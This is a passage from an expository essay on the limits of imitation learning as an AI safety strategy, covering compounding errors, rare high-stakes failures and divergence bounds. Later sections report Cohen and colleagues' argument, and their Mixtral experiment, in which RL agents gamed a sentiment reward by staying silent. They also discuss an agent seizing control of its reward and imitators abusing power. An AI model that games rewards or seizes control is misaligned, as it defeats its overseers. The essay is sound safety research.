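Confidence doesn't reliably protect a model either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how well a model's success rate on a problem predicts its success rate after an earlier wrong answer. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

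Models sometimes recover from errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into one step of correct chains of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the error led to a wrong answer. In terms of the earlier bounds, many of these errors had a small u.

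An early answer can also affect later answers to different questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The effect appeared in 22 openly available models, including three base models, which are the closest of these to pure imitators. Removing a single pattern of internal activity, shared across topics, left at most 17 percent of the effect. Some of the effect may be good imitation, because people also try to be consistent. But if an imitator first gives an answer the human would not have given, its later answers will be consistent with that error.

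### The objection that comes once in 100 rounds

A repeated error can do harm without leading the imitator into unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky (2015) described such a case in an online discussion with Christiano about two versions of an AI, one that takes instructions from a human operator and one that replaces the operator with predictions of what the operator would say. He asked Christiano to imagine an important statement, such as an objection, that the human would make in at least one round out of 100. In any single round, the best guess is that the human won't make it. But if the statement is missing from all 100 rounds, the result is catastrophic.

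Suppose the human objects with a probability of 1 percent in each round, independently of the other rounds. The objection then appears at least once in 100 rounds with a probability of 63 percent. If the imitator objects with a probability of 0.1 percent, this falls to just under 10 percent. The KL divergence from human to imitator in each round is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

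An error of 0.9 percentage points per round grows to about 54 points over the whole run. An imitator that always picks the most likely action does even worse, because it never objects, even if it has learned the human's probabilities perfectly.

A penalty of 0.014 nats per round is small but enough to learn from. After 1,000 recorded rounds, the evidence typically favors the correct rate over the lower one by more than a million to one, so a learner that can represent the correct rate will find it quickly. A misspecified learner may not, because it has to be inaccurate somewhere, and it will keep this error if fixing it would increase its loss elsewhere by more than 0.014 nats per round.

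Yudkowsky expected Christiano to respond that a sensible human keeps track of whether anyone has objected. If nobody has by round 100, the human is very likely to object then, and an imitator that stays silent makes a large and obvious prediction error. The example almost requires the human to keep track, because one who had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting each round would stay silent throughout 37 percent of runs and cause the catastrophe even without an imitator.

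The answer works if the recordings are suitable. Suppose the human has a 1 percent chance of objecting in each of the first 99 rounds and, if no objection has come by then, a 99 percent chance in the last. An imitator that still assigns an objection a probability of 0.1 percent in round 100 incurs a penalty of about 6.8 nats there, nearly 500 times the penalty in any earlier round. Since 37 percent of recordings reach round 100 without an objection, training would be unlikely to miss the error.

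But a more reliable human leaves fewer such recordings. A human who has a 10 percent chance of objecting in each round stays silent for 99 rounds about once in 34,000 runs. An imitator with a 1 percent chance stays silent that long in 37 percent of its runs, over 12,000 times as often. The imitator will regularly reach a situation that the training data barely cover, because the careful human rarely reached it.

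The human also has to remember the earlier rounds. Yudkowsky noted that people might behave differently if they had not experienced the 99 simulated rounds before the current one. This is a serious problem for Christiano's proposed system. Each imitated person in it works only briefly, so none of them can notice what has gone unsaid unless the system passes along a record of it.

Worse, an imitator can wrongly treat its own silence as evidence about the human. It then becomes less likely to object as the silence continues, when a person should become more likely to. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a human who objects at 1 percent per round and a human who never objects. Its probability of objecting starts at 0.5 percent. After it counts 99 rounds of its own silence as evidence, that probability falls to 0.27 percent.

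Yudkowsky replied that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. If a project drifts a little each round, and the human corrects it about once in 100 rounds and the imitator once in 1,000, the project drifts about ten times as far between corrections under the imitator. The imitator never makes a large prediction error. Christiano's expected answer therefore doesn't handle the slow decline, though it does handle the case with a deadline if the human remembers and the recordings include long silences.

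### When it helps for errors to come together

As the bookkeeping example showed, one advantage of cascades over scattered errors is that they leave more runs error-free. The table below keeps that example's average of one wrong step per 1,000-step run but varies the size of the clusters, which occur independently of one another.

| Wrong steps in each cluster | Runs with no wrong step | Runs with ten or more wrong steps |
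|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 percent | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 90.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent | 1 percent |

At a given average error rate, clustering makes success more likely if a single wrong step ruins the task, as in a long proof that nobody checks. An estimate of the chance of a flawless run that treats errors as independent will then be too pessimistic. If people can repair a few scattered mistakes but not ten at once, clustering makes failure more likely, and assuming independence will make the estimate far too optimistic. Clustering is dangerous in the same way for a takeover that requires a long series of acts uncharacteristic of the human being imitated.

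Clustering also makes catching the first mistake more valuable. In the addition task, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. A check that found each wrong total and removed it from the history would therefore prevent later mistakes as well. Such a check would not help with an operator's missing objection, because silence in any single round is not a mistake it could detect.

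## Errors concentrated in rare, high-stakes situations

In a high-stakes situation, a single wrong action can do irreversible harm. Suppose a driving program always does the wrong thing at a level crossing where the barrier is stuck open and a train is coming, and it meets such a crossing once in a million steps. These errors would raise its average error rate from 0.1 percent to 0.1001 percent. But a fleet of 1,000 cars running the program at ten steps a second would drive a billion steps in a little over a day and make this error about 1,000 times.

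The fault also barely raises the logarithmic penalty used in behavior cloning. If the program gives braking a probability of 1 percent at these crossings, its average penalty rises by less than five millionths of a nat per step.

### How much testing would find the fault

A program with an error rate of one in a million has a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ of completing n independent test steps without an error. That probability falls to 5 percent at about three million steps. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an engineer therefore needs about three million error-free steps, or about 4.7 million steps if one error turns up. A program that passes could still make almost 1,000 errors in a billion steps. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, she needs about three billion error-free steps.

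The test steps also have to come from the mix of situations that the program will meet in use. Recordings of a careful driver have the wrong mix, because the program gets into situations that the driver avoided. A test in a city without level crossings would miss a fault that appears only at level crossings, however long the test ran.

Testing takes far fewer steps if the engineer knows which situation to worry about, because she can stage it. If the program handles 300 staged crossings correctly, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails at no more than 1 percent of them. Since real crossings come up once in a million steps, they then add at most one error in 100 million steps. She would need about 300 million ordinary test steps to establish a limit that low. It is therefore practical to test for dangers that engineers have thought of, provided that the staged version is realistic,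 but dangers nobody has listed still require the much longer ordinary testing.

### When a good average is enough

For many tasks, only average behavior matters. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls such situations low-stakes, meaning that we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

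Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The most that a single decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions before retraining takes effect is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρk√T

Suppose an AI that imitates a bookkeeper can lose at most $10 per decision, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit on total losses over 100 million decisions is $10 million, or ten cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the limit is one cent per decision. But if a single decision can cost $10 billion, the limit is too high to be useful.

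Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also argues that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Some error would therefore remain after any amount of retraining, but people may be able to tolerate it in a low-stakes setting.

Engineers can sometimes turn a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. If the bank holds every large payment for a week while someone reviews it, a wrong payment causes only a minor problem. But Christiano points out that a world full of such safeguards could still deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that people don't understand.

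### Why rare situations attract error

An imitator usually has less data about rare situations than about common ones, so it tends to be less accurate in them. Their rarity is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the imitator were equally accurate in both. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in the simplest setting, this shortage of data puts a lower limit on the loss of any learner.

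The learner receives N recorded runs. In the example used in the proof, one situation is common and the others are rare, each with a probability of 1/(N + 1) at any step. Each situation has one right action, which leads to a new situation chosen at random. Every other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. The right action can change from step to step, so a record from step 5 doesn't help the learner at step 6.

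If 100 rare situations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at a given step, 999 recordings will miss about 37 of them at that step. The learner then has about a 3.7 percent chance of facing a situation for which it has no record and can only guess. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in the worst case, any learner's expected loss is at least of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of situations, H is the number of steps in a run, and N is the number of recordings. If the demonstrator never acts randomly, behavior cloning matches this limit up to a constant, and all of its loss comes from runs that reach a situation missing from the recordings.

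*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains that in an unseen situation, the learner doesn't know what the expert would have done or what each action leads to. A perfect simulator supplies only the second piece of information. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a loss of order |S|H/N can remain even with that knowledge, because a simulator of a level crossing, for example, doesn't show what a particular driver would do there. Letting the learner question the expert during training doesn't improve the worst case either. It could help if the learner can ask after training, when it reaches an unfamiliar situation, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator can.

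This setting assumes that situations are unrelated to each other, but a neural network would respond to a new crossing much as it does to similar crossings in its training data. The result is therefore most relevant when the human's choice follows no pattern found in that data.

A similar result holds for facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, but it can't use a rule to work out a lunch that its training text never mentioned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated, roughly, if statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

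The share of facts seen only once estimates how much the data have missed. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 recorded facts appear once. Any one of these 200 would be new to the learner if we removed it from the data, so the next fact has about a 20 percent chance of being new. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this estimate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

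error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question was answered only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 percent and N is a billion, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.9 percent wrong. *Innovation* (2026) states the earlier result in terms of facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model's rate of falsehoods is roughly the probability of such facts, as long as unseen statements vastly outnumber the training examples.

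The people who wrote down the birthdays knew them, but a model that imitates their writing picks up their confident tone without knowing the birthdays. Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only for base models, because a model can avoid them by saying "I don't know". A model that does this is no longer calibrated to the text people wrote, so an imitator has to depart from its demonstrators to be honest about what it doesn't know.

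Kalai and colleagues propose tests whose instructions state how confident the model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. The same calculation applies to actions. If a wrong action does 999,999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the imitator should act only when its confidence is above 99.9999 percent.

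Engineers could also estimate how often the demonstrator would run into something new by counting the situations that occur only once in their recordings. The estimate depends on how they group situations. If every camera frame counts as its own situation, the estimate is 100 percent, because no two frames are identical. If all level crossings count as one situation, the crossing with the stuck barrier doesn't count as new.

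### The tenth barrel

In his 2015 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave an example in which even a good learner makes a serious mistake. A human can look inside ten barrels, but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI still predicts "red", which appalls the human because the two colors are so different.

"Red" was a reasonable guess from the data, even though the human thinks the mistake is obvious. If the learner starts out treating every share of red barrels as equally likely, then after nine reds in a row, the probability of a tenth is 10/11, or about 91 percent. More computing power or a larger model class won't improve this guess, because the first nine answers don't determine the tenth.

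Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's claim that replacing a sensible human operator with predictions would cause a catastrophe only if a prediction was obviously and badly wrong, or if the original system would have failed anyway. The example shows that a prediction that is "obviously wrong" to a human can be "reasonable given previously observed data" to a learner. Safety requires accurate predictions, and he saw the gap between reasonable and accurate predictions as the reason to keep humans involved.

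The barrels stand for questions of value whose answers don't follow from the answers to earlier questions. A commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion that Cohen started, gives a more concrete case. Suppose the people who provide the training data care about having real experiences, but nothing in training gives them a reason to show it. Their imitators might then fill the universe with people in virtual reality who don't know their lives are fake, because the recordings would contain no evidence against doing so.

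A natural response is to have the system act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, for example by asking for help. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for this because he thinks AI systems will inevitably meet conditions unlike their training. He notes that researchers have studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in tasks such as image classification, but have done much less work on detection in systems that take actions. Detection can be difficult, as in the barrel example, where the tenth barrel looks just like the other nine from outside.

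A calibrated learner would be about 9 percent unsure about the tenth barrel, which is enough to make it ask when the stakes are high. After 999 red barrels, though, it would be only 0.1 percent unsure about the next. As in Christiano's example of the 1,000 decisions, it could be safe only if it asked every time.

### From divergence to the probability of an event

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an imitator with a cautious agent that learns from a human mentor. It says that the imitator might have a weaker safety guarantee but predicts that it would "mostly only act in the way the mentor would". For high-stakes situations, we need to know how often the imitator would act differently from the mentor.

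Let d be the KL divergence from human to imitator over a whole task, and suppose the human never causes a certain event, such as driving in front of a train. Let q be the probability that the imitator causes it. If we record only whether the event happened and ignore everything else, the divergence can't go up. The human's probability of "no event" is 1 and the imitator's is 1 − q, so

−ln(1 − q) ≤ d, and therefore q ≤ 1 − e^(−d)

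An imitator reaches this limit if it copies the human exactly in most runs and causes the event in all the others. Divergence adds up over the steps of a task, so 0.001 nats per step becomes 1 nat over 1,000 steps. With a divergence of 1 nat, the probability of the event can be as high as 63 percent.

The divergence from imitator to human gives a different limit. If the human causes the event with probability p and this divergence is d, then

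q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ d

The table shows how likely an event can become under the imitator if its probability under the human is one in a billion.

| Divergence over the whole task | Limit if measured from human to imitator | Limit if measured from imitator to human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 63 percent | 6 percent |
| 0.1 nats | 9.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 0.01 nats | 1 percent | 0.08 percent |
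| 0.000001 nats | 1 in a million | 1 in 4.4 million |

Behavior cloning reduces the divergence from human to imitator, which limits the risk less tightly than the divergence in the other direction. To get the risk down to one in a million, engineers would need a divergence of a millionth of a nat over the entire task. Confirming that the divergence is this small would take millions of recordings, as with Yudkowsky's malicious predictor.

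Even a small divergence from imitator to human gives limited protection against events the human might cause. The limit on the imitator's probability of causing such an event depends on the logarithm of the human's probability, so imitating a more careful human helps little. If the human's probability falls from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, a divergence of 1 nat still allows the imitator to cause the event with a probability of about 2.7 percent.

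### A cap on how much likelier any action can become

Both divergences are averages, so they can be small even if the imitator is wildly different from the human in a few situations. A premise that would support the safety argument is a cap that applies to every action a in every situation s:

π̂(a|s) ≤ c · π(a|s)

As before, π is the human's policy and π̂ the imitator's, while c is a number slightly above 1. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses to them. If the environment responds in the same way to both, any run of H steps is at most cᴴ times as likely under the imitator as under the human. Adding up all the runs in which an event occurs gives

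probability under imitator ≤ cᴴ × probability under human

If c is 1.001, an event over 1,000 steps can be at most 2.7 times as likely under the imitator as under the human. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the human therefore has at most a 2.7-in-a-billion chance under the imitator. This cap also keeps the divergence from imitator to human below 1 nat, but that limit on divergence alone would allow the same event a probability as high as 6 percent.

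The cap gets weaker quickly as tasks get longer. Over 10,000 steps, the same c allows 22,000-fold growth, enough to turn 1 in a billion into about 1 in 46,000. To limit the growth to 2.7-fold again, c would have to be 1.0001.

The cap also covers omissions, because doing nothing is an action. In the earlier example of the missing objection, the human stays silent in 99 percent of rounds and the imitator in 99.9 percent. The imitator is 1.009 times as likely to stay silent, so a cap of 1.001 rules it out. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on preserving unlikeliness relies on a similar cap, equal to 1 plus the probability of asking for help.

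### Could anyone know that the cap holds?

Sampling a person's decisions won't establish a tight bound on a program's imitation error. Suppose a driver brakes half the time in some situation, and an engineer wants to check that the program's probability of braking is at most 0.1 percent higher than his, or 0.5005. Even if she knows the program's probability exactly, she needs about four million of the driver's decisions in that situation for a difference of that size to equal two standard errors. For an action he takes once in a million times, she needs about four trillion. She would also have to repeat this for every situation, including those that nobody has recorded.

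Most language models exceed the cap if there is any text the human would never write, because the cap for that text is zero and, as Kalai and Vempala note, language models commonly give every string of text a positive probability. Developers could delete the least likely actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Deleting actions with a total probability of 0.1 percent makes the others about 1.001 times as likely. But this would not remove a dangerous action that the imitator gives a high probability, and it might remove a human's rare but important objection.

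Developers can also build the cap into the algorithm, as Cohen and colleagues do. But their method is guaranteed to work only if, for every action in every situation, at least one leading model gives the action a probability no higher than the human's. Nobody can check this condition in situations missing from the recordings.

A more modest requirement, which limits errors only on irreversible actions, may be achievable. Suppose engineers can list the irreversible actions in a task, such as deleting a backup or opening a valve, and each run offers at most ten opportunities to take one wrongly. If the human has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each time, and the imitator is at most twice as likely to do so, the total risk is at most 20 in a billion per run. The imitator can make any number of mistakes at other steps without exceeding this limit.

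This needs far less accuracy than a cap of 1.001 at every step. But the list must be complete, and the human must be safe at every moment on it, including any that would arise only from the imitator's mistakes.

### When the human isn't safe either

A person who is harmless in ordinary life may cause harm in an extreme situation. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether many fast imitations of people could safely prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. One participant objected that people are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but often stop being so when they gain it. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in AI safety debates, shared the concern that humans, and therefore their imitations, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

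If so, even a perfect cap would give little protection. Nobody knows how likely a well-meaning person put in charge of thousands of tireless assistants would be to abuse that power, but suppose the probability is 5 percent. A perfect imitator would also abuse it 5 percent of the time, and an imitator whose event probabilities can grow 2.7-fold might do so 13.5 percent of the time.

Dai also asked what would happen if an imitation realized that it was managing other imitations. It would then have good reason to suspect that it was one itself, a situation far outside the experience of the people it learned from. Cohen thought such problems were minor compared with the usual risks of advanced AI. If the demonstrators were well-adjusted, he didn't expect everyone to die, however strange things became for their imitations. He also argued that human operators could control the imitations with rewards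 and punishments, since societies have already solved the problem of governing large numbers of people. Dai replied that no known solution is very robust, and that so much power might also corrupt the operators.

Cohen's design asks the real humans to act whenever their next action is likely to teach the imitator a lot. This helps if the imitator can't predict what the humans would do in an extreme situation. But if they would do something terrible, asking them makes the imitation more accurate without making it safer.

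## Errors that lean in one direction, and optimization that finds them

Suppose an imitator makes 10,000 payment errors of one dollar each. If each payment is equally likely to be too high or too low, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about $100, because the total of random errors grows only with the square root of their number. If every payment is too high, the total error is $10,000.

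Even a slight lean matters in the long run. If 51 percent of the errors are too high, the lean adds two cents per error on average. After 2,500 errors, the total from the lean is about as large as the total from chance. After a million errors, the lean adds up to $20,000, compared with about $1,000 from chance.

Errors that lean in one direction can also change the outcome of a vote. If each person on a panel of 1,001 has an independent 49 percent chance of approving a proposal, a majority will approve it about 26 percent of the time. If each person is replaced by an imitator with an independent 54 percent chance of approving it, a majority will approve it more than 99 percent of the time.

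### Do imitations of people lean?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people would. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had it answer new questions as that person, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The 1,784 people answered the same new questions themselves, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes.

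The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated averaged only 0.20.

The twins' average answer differed from the people's average by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that a survey of only ten people would have a typical error of roughly that size. Surveying more people would reduce the error, but asking more twins would not help, because their errors lean in the same direction.

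Many of the differences leaned in a recognizable direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their humans' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. They also rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. The twins tended to answer every factual question correctly. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which suggests that a panel of twins would underrepresent unusual views.

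Peng and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data and had not predicted them, so the direction of each one needs confirmation. GPT-4.1 is also not a pure imitator, so the patterns could come from its training text, from later training on human feedback, or from the instructions its developer gives it.

The tendency to be too rational has more support. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They measured how closely choices followed the rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. The correlation with this rule was 0.48 for people. It was 0.94 when GPT-4o reasoned in writing and then predicted what a person would choose, and 0.90 when GPT-4o made the choice itself in the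 role of a participant.

The lean was stronger in more capable models. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest model tested, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and 0.80 for the version with 70 billion. The lean did not appear when the models answered without reasoning first, but their predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. In one variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and these predictions were closer to what humans had chosen than its predictions for humans were.

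A human judge might not notice this lean, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues also had models infer someone's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. An imitator that is too rational could therefore pass as human while acting differently from any human. The researchers suggest that one cause of the lean may be editing, which removes mistakes from the published text that models learn from. But developers had tuned all of these models to human preferences, so the study can't show whether imitation alone would produce the lean.

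Other errors lean in different directions in different models. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two OpenAI models were more cautious about lotteries than the people they simulated. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking. Combining models from several developers might cancel such errors, but running more copies of one model would not.

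Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. Bini and Jin (2026) tested several families of language models on a large set of experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers. On tasks about beliefs, they often gave the rational answer, which is an imitation error when people would answer differently.

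These studies show that imitation error can lean in one direction, but they measured opinions and small bets, so they are not evidence that it leans toward dangerous acts.

### A model trained only to predict people's choices

Centaur is closer to a pure imitator. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training counted only errors in predicting the human responses, so this stage was behavior cloning.

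Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than Llama did before the extra training, and better than models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Its average logarithmic penalty was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the psychologists' models. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices and respond to the results. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, while people earned 52.8, and it explored the machines about as much as they did.

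Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found larger differences when Centaur made its own choices. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid out 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 rounds these odds swapped. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting a simulated learner's choices. But when Centaur played the game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama's switching was closer to the learner's.

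Centaur also made more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Many of these errors came from sticking with a rule after it had changed. Centaur seems to lean toward repetition, like the driving program that copies its own last action. This bias can be hard to notice when a model predicts someone else's choices well.

The evidence is mixed. The comparison in the slot machine task was with a computer model of a learner. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had earlier used a different measure in the same task and found that Centaur's exploration was human-like.

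Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition. This alone does little to weaken the safety argument, which requires only the right behavior. Liu and Ding (2026) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. This matters more, because an imitator that misunderstands a description of a new situation can't be expected to do what a person would do there.

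Training on human choices did not produce better digital twins either. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the underlying model, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the format of their questions, may explain the result.

### Searching for the imitator's errors

So far the imitator has sampled its actions, taking each one with the probability it has learned. Its errors are then only as frequent as those probabilities imply, but optimization can make them far more common.

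Suppose an AI that imitates a bookkeeper drafts financial plans, and one draft in 10,000 counts a loan as income, which makes the plan look extremely profitable. A company that asks for one draft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting this error. If it instead asks the same AI for 10,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest forecast profit, the chance rises to 63 percent.

Reinforcement learning is a more powerful search of this kind, because it changes the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers often restrain it with a penalty or limit on the KL divergence from the trained policy to the imitator. The cost of exploiting a rare behavior is then easy to calculate. If the imitator follows some course of action with probability p, a policy that always follows it, and otherwise copies the imitator, has a divergence of

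ln(1/p)

This is 9.2 nats for a course of action with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 20.7 nats for one in a billion. Even very rare behavior therefore requires fairly few nats. Behavior to which the imitator gives zero probability requires infinitely many, so any finite limit rules it out. So if the imitation were perfect, the trained policy could never do anything the human would never do.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show why this protection fails with an ideal Bayesian imitator that is still learning about the human. Their imitator considers every policy that a computer program can compute, so realizability holds if the human's policy is computable. Before seeing any data, it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

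Suppose a bookkeeper has never handled an invoice for more than a million dollars. One hypothesis is that she will treat such an invoice as carefully as any other. Another is that she will act normally until the first invoice that large arrives and then do whatever brings the highest reward. The two hypotheses make identical predictions about every invoice so far, so the records are not evidence for one over the other.

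The second program needs extra instructions to recognize the event and search for the highest reward. If these take 100 bits, it has about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. Simpler strange behavior takes fewer bits and so gets more weight. The real bookkeeper would never behave this way, but nothing in the imitator's data rules it out.

If we only sampled from the imitator, it would almost certainly never act on this hypothesis. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for the large invoice and then deliberately act as the hypothesis predicts. Its first few strange actions account for most of its divergence from the imitator. Those actions are also evidence for the hypothesis, so the imitator soon assigns high probability to more of the same, and the remaining actions add little divergence.

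The theorem makes this precise. Let U be the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any value v below the best that the agent could achieve, there is a policy worth more than v with

KL(policy to imitator) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d accounts for the code for the search. The values are expected values according to the imitator's own predictions of the world.

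If the terms in the brackets add up to 100 bits, the limit is about 144 nats. This covers everything the agent does afterwards, so over a million steps it averages only 0.00014 nats per step. The limit does not depend on the length of the run or on how safe the human is.

More training data helps very little. It helps only by making first-time events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life. The recent one takes only slightly longer to describe.

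The result is dangerous only if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that a capable agent could secure such a reward permanently only by taking control of the reward away from people. Unlike Christiano's argument, this one doesn't require beings who deliberately insert mistakes into the predictions, because the optimizer itself searches for high-reward policies and can find the dangerous ones if the imitator doesn't rule them out.

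### The silent teacher

No real system can consider every program, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. The imitator was the base version of Mixtral, which was trained to predict the next token. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on top of Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. A second program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward.

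Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be too, and an empty reply received a neutral rating of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. They used most of their nats on the first few silences and almost none on later ones, as the theory predicts.

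Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated the untrained base model's teacher above the 10-nat agents in 85 percent of pairs and above the 20-nat agents in 89 percent.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern certain if the imitator produces it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model that imitates them. Their view is a guess, because nobody can measure how likely such a conversation is among the people who wrote Mixtral's training text.

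When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget stayed the same, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily push an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior. It does not test whether the highest rewards generally come from simple policies. The behavior it found was silence, which is simple for other reasons and is rude rather than catastrophic.

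### A more cautious imitator to start from

Cohen and colleagues propose using the querying imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. Suppose three leading models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they give a harmful action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives the action the weighted average, 0.0013, so an agent can take it with certainty at a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from the imitator. The querying imitator gives the action zero probability, so any finite limit on KL divergence rules it out.

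As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A policy therefore diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as it diverges from the human, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

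Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic models. Cohen and colleagues mention training a group of networks as a possible approximation, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend it without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Another weakness of the remedy is that the agent must sometimes decline to act and ask a human.

Misspecification can also break the guarantee, as it does in the yes-or-no example once only the 2/3 model remains.

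Even when the guarantee holds, if the human has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some event, a policy within 10 nats of the human can have about a 52 percent chance of causing it.

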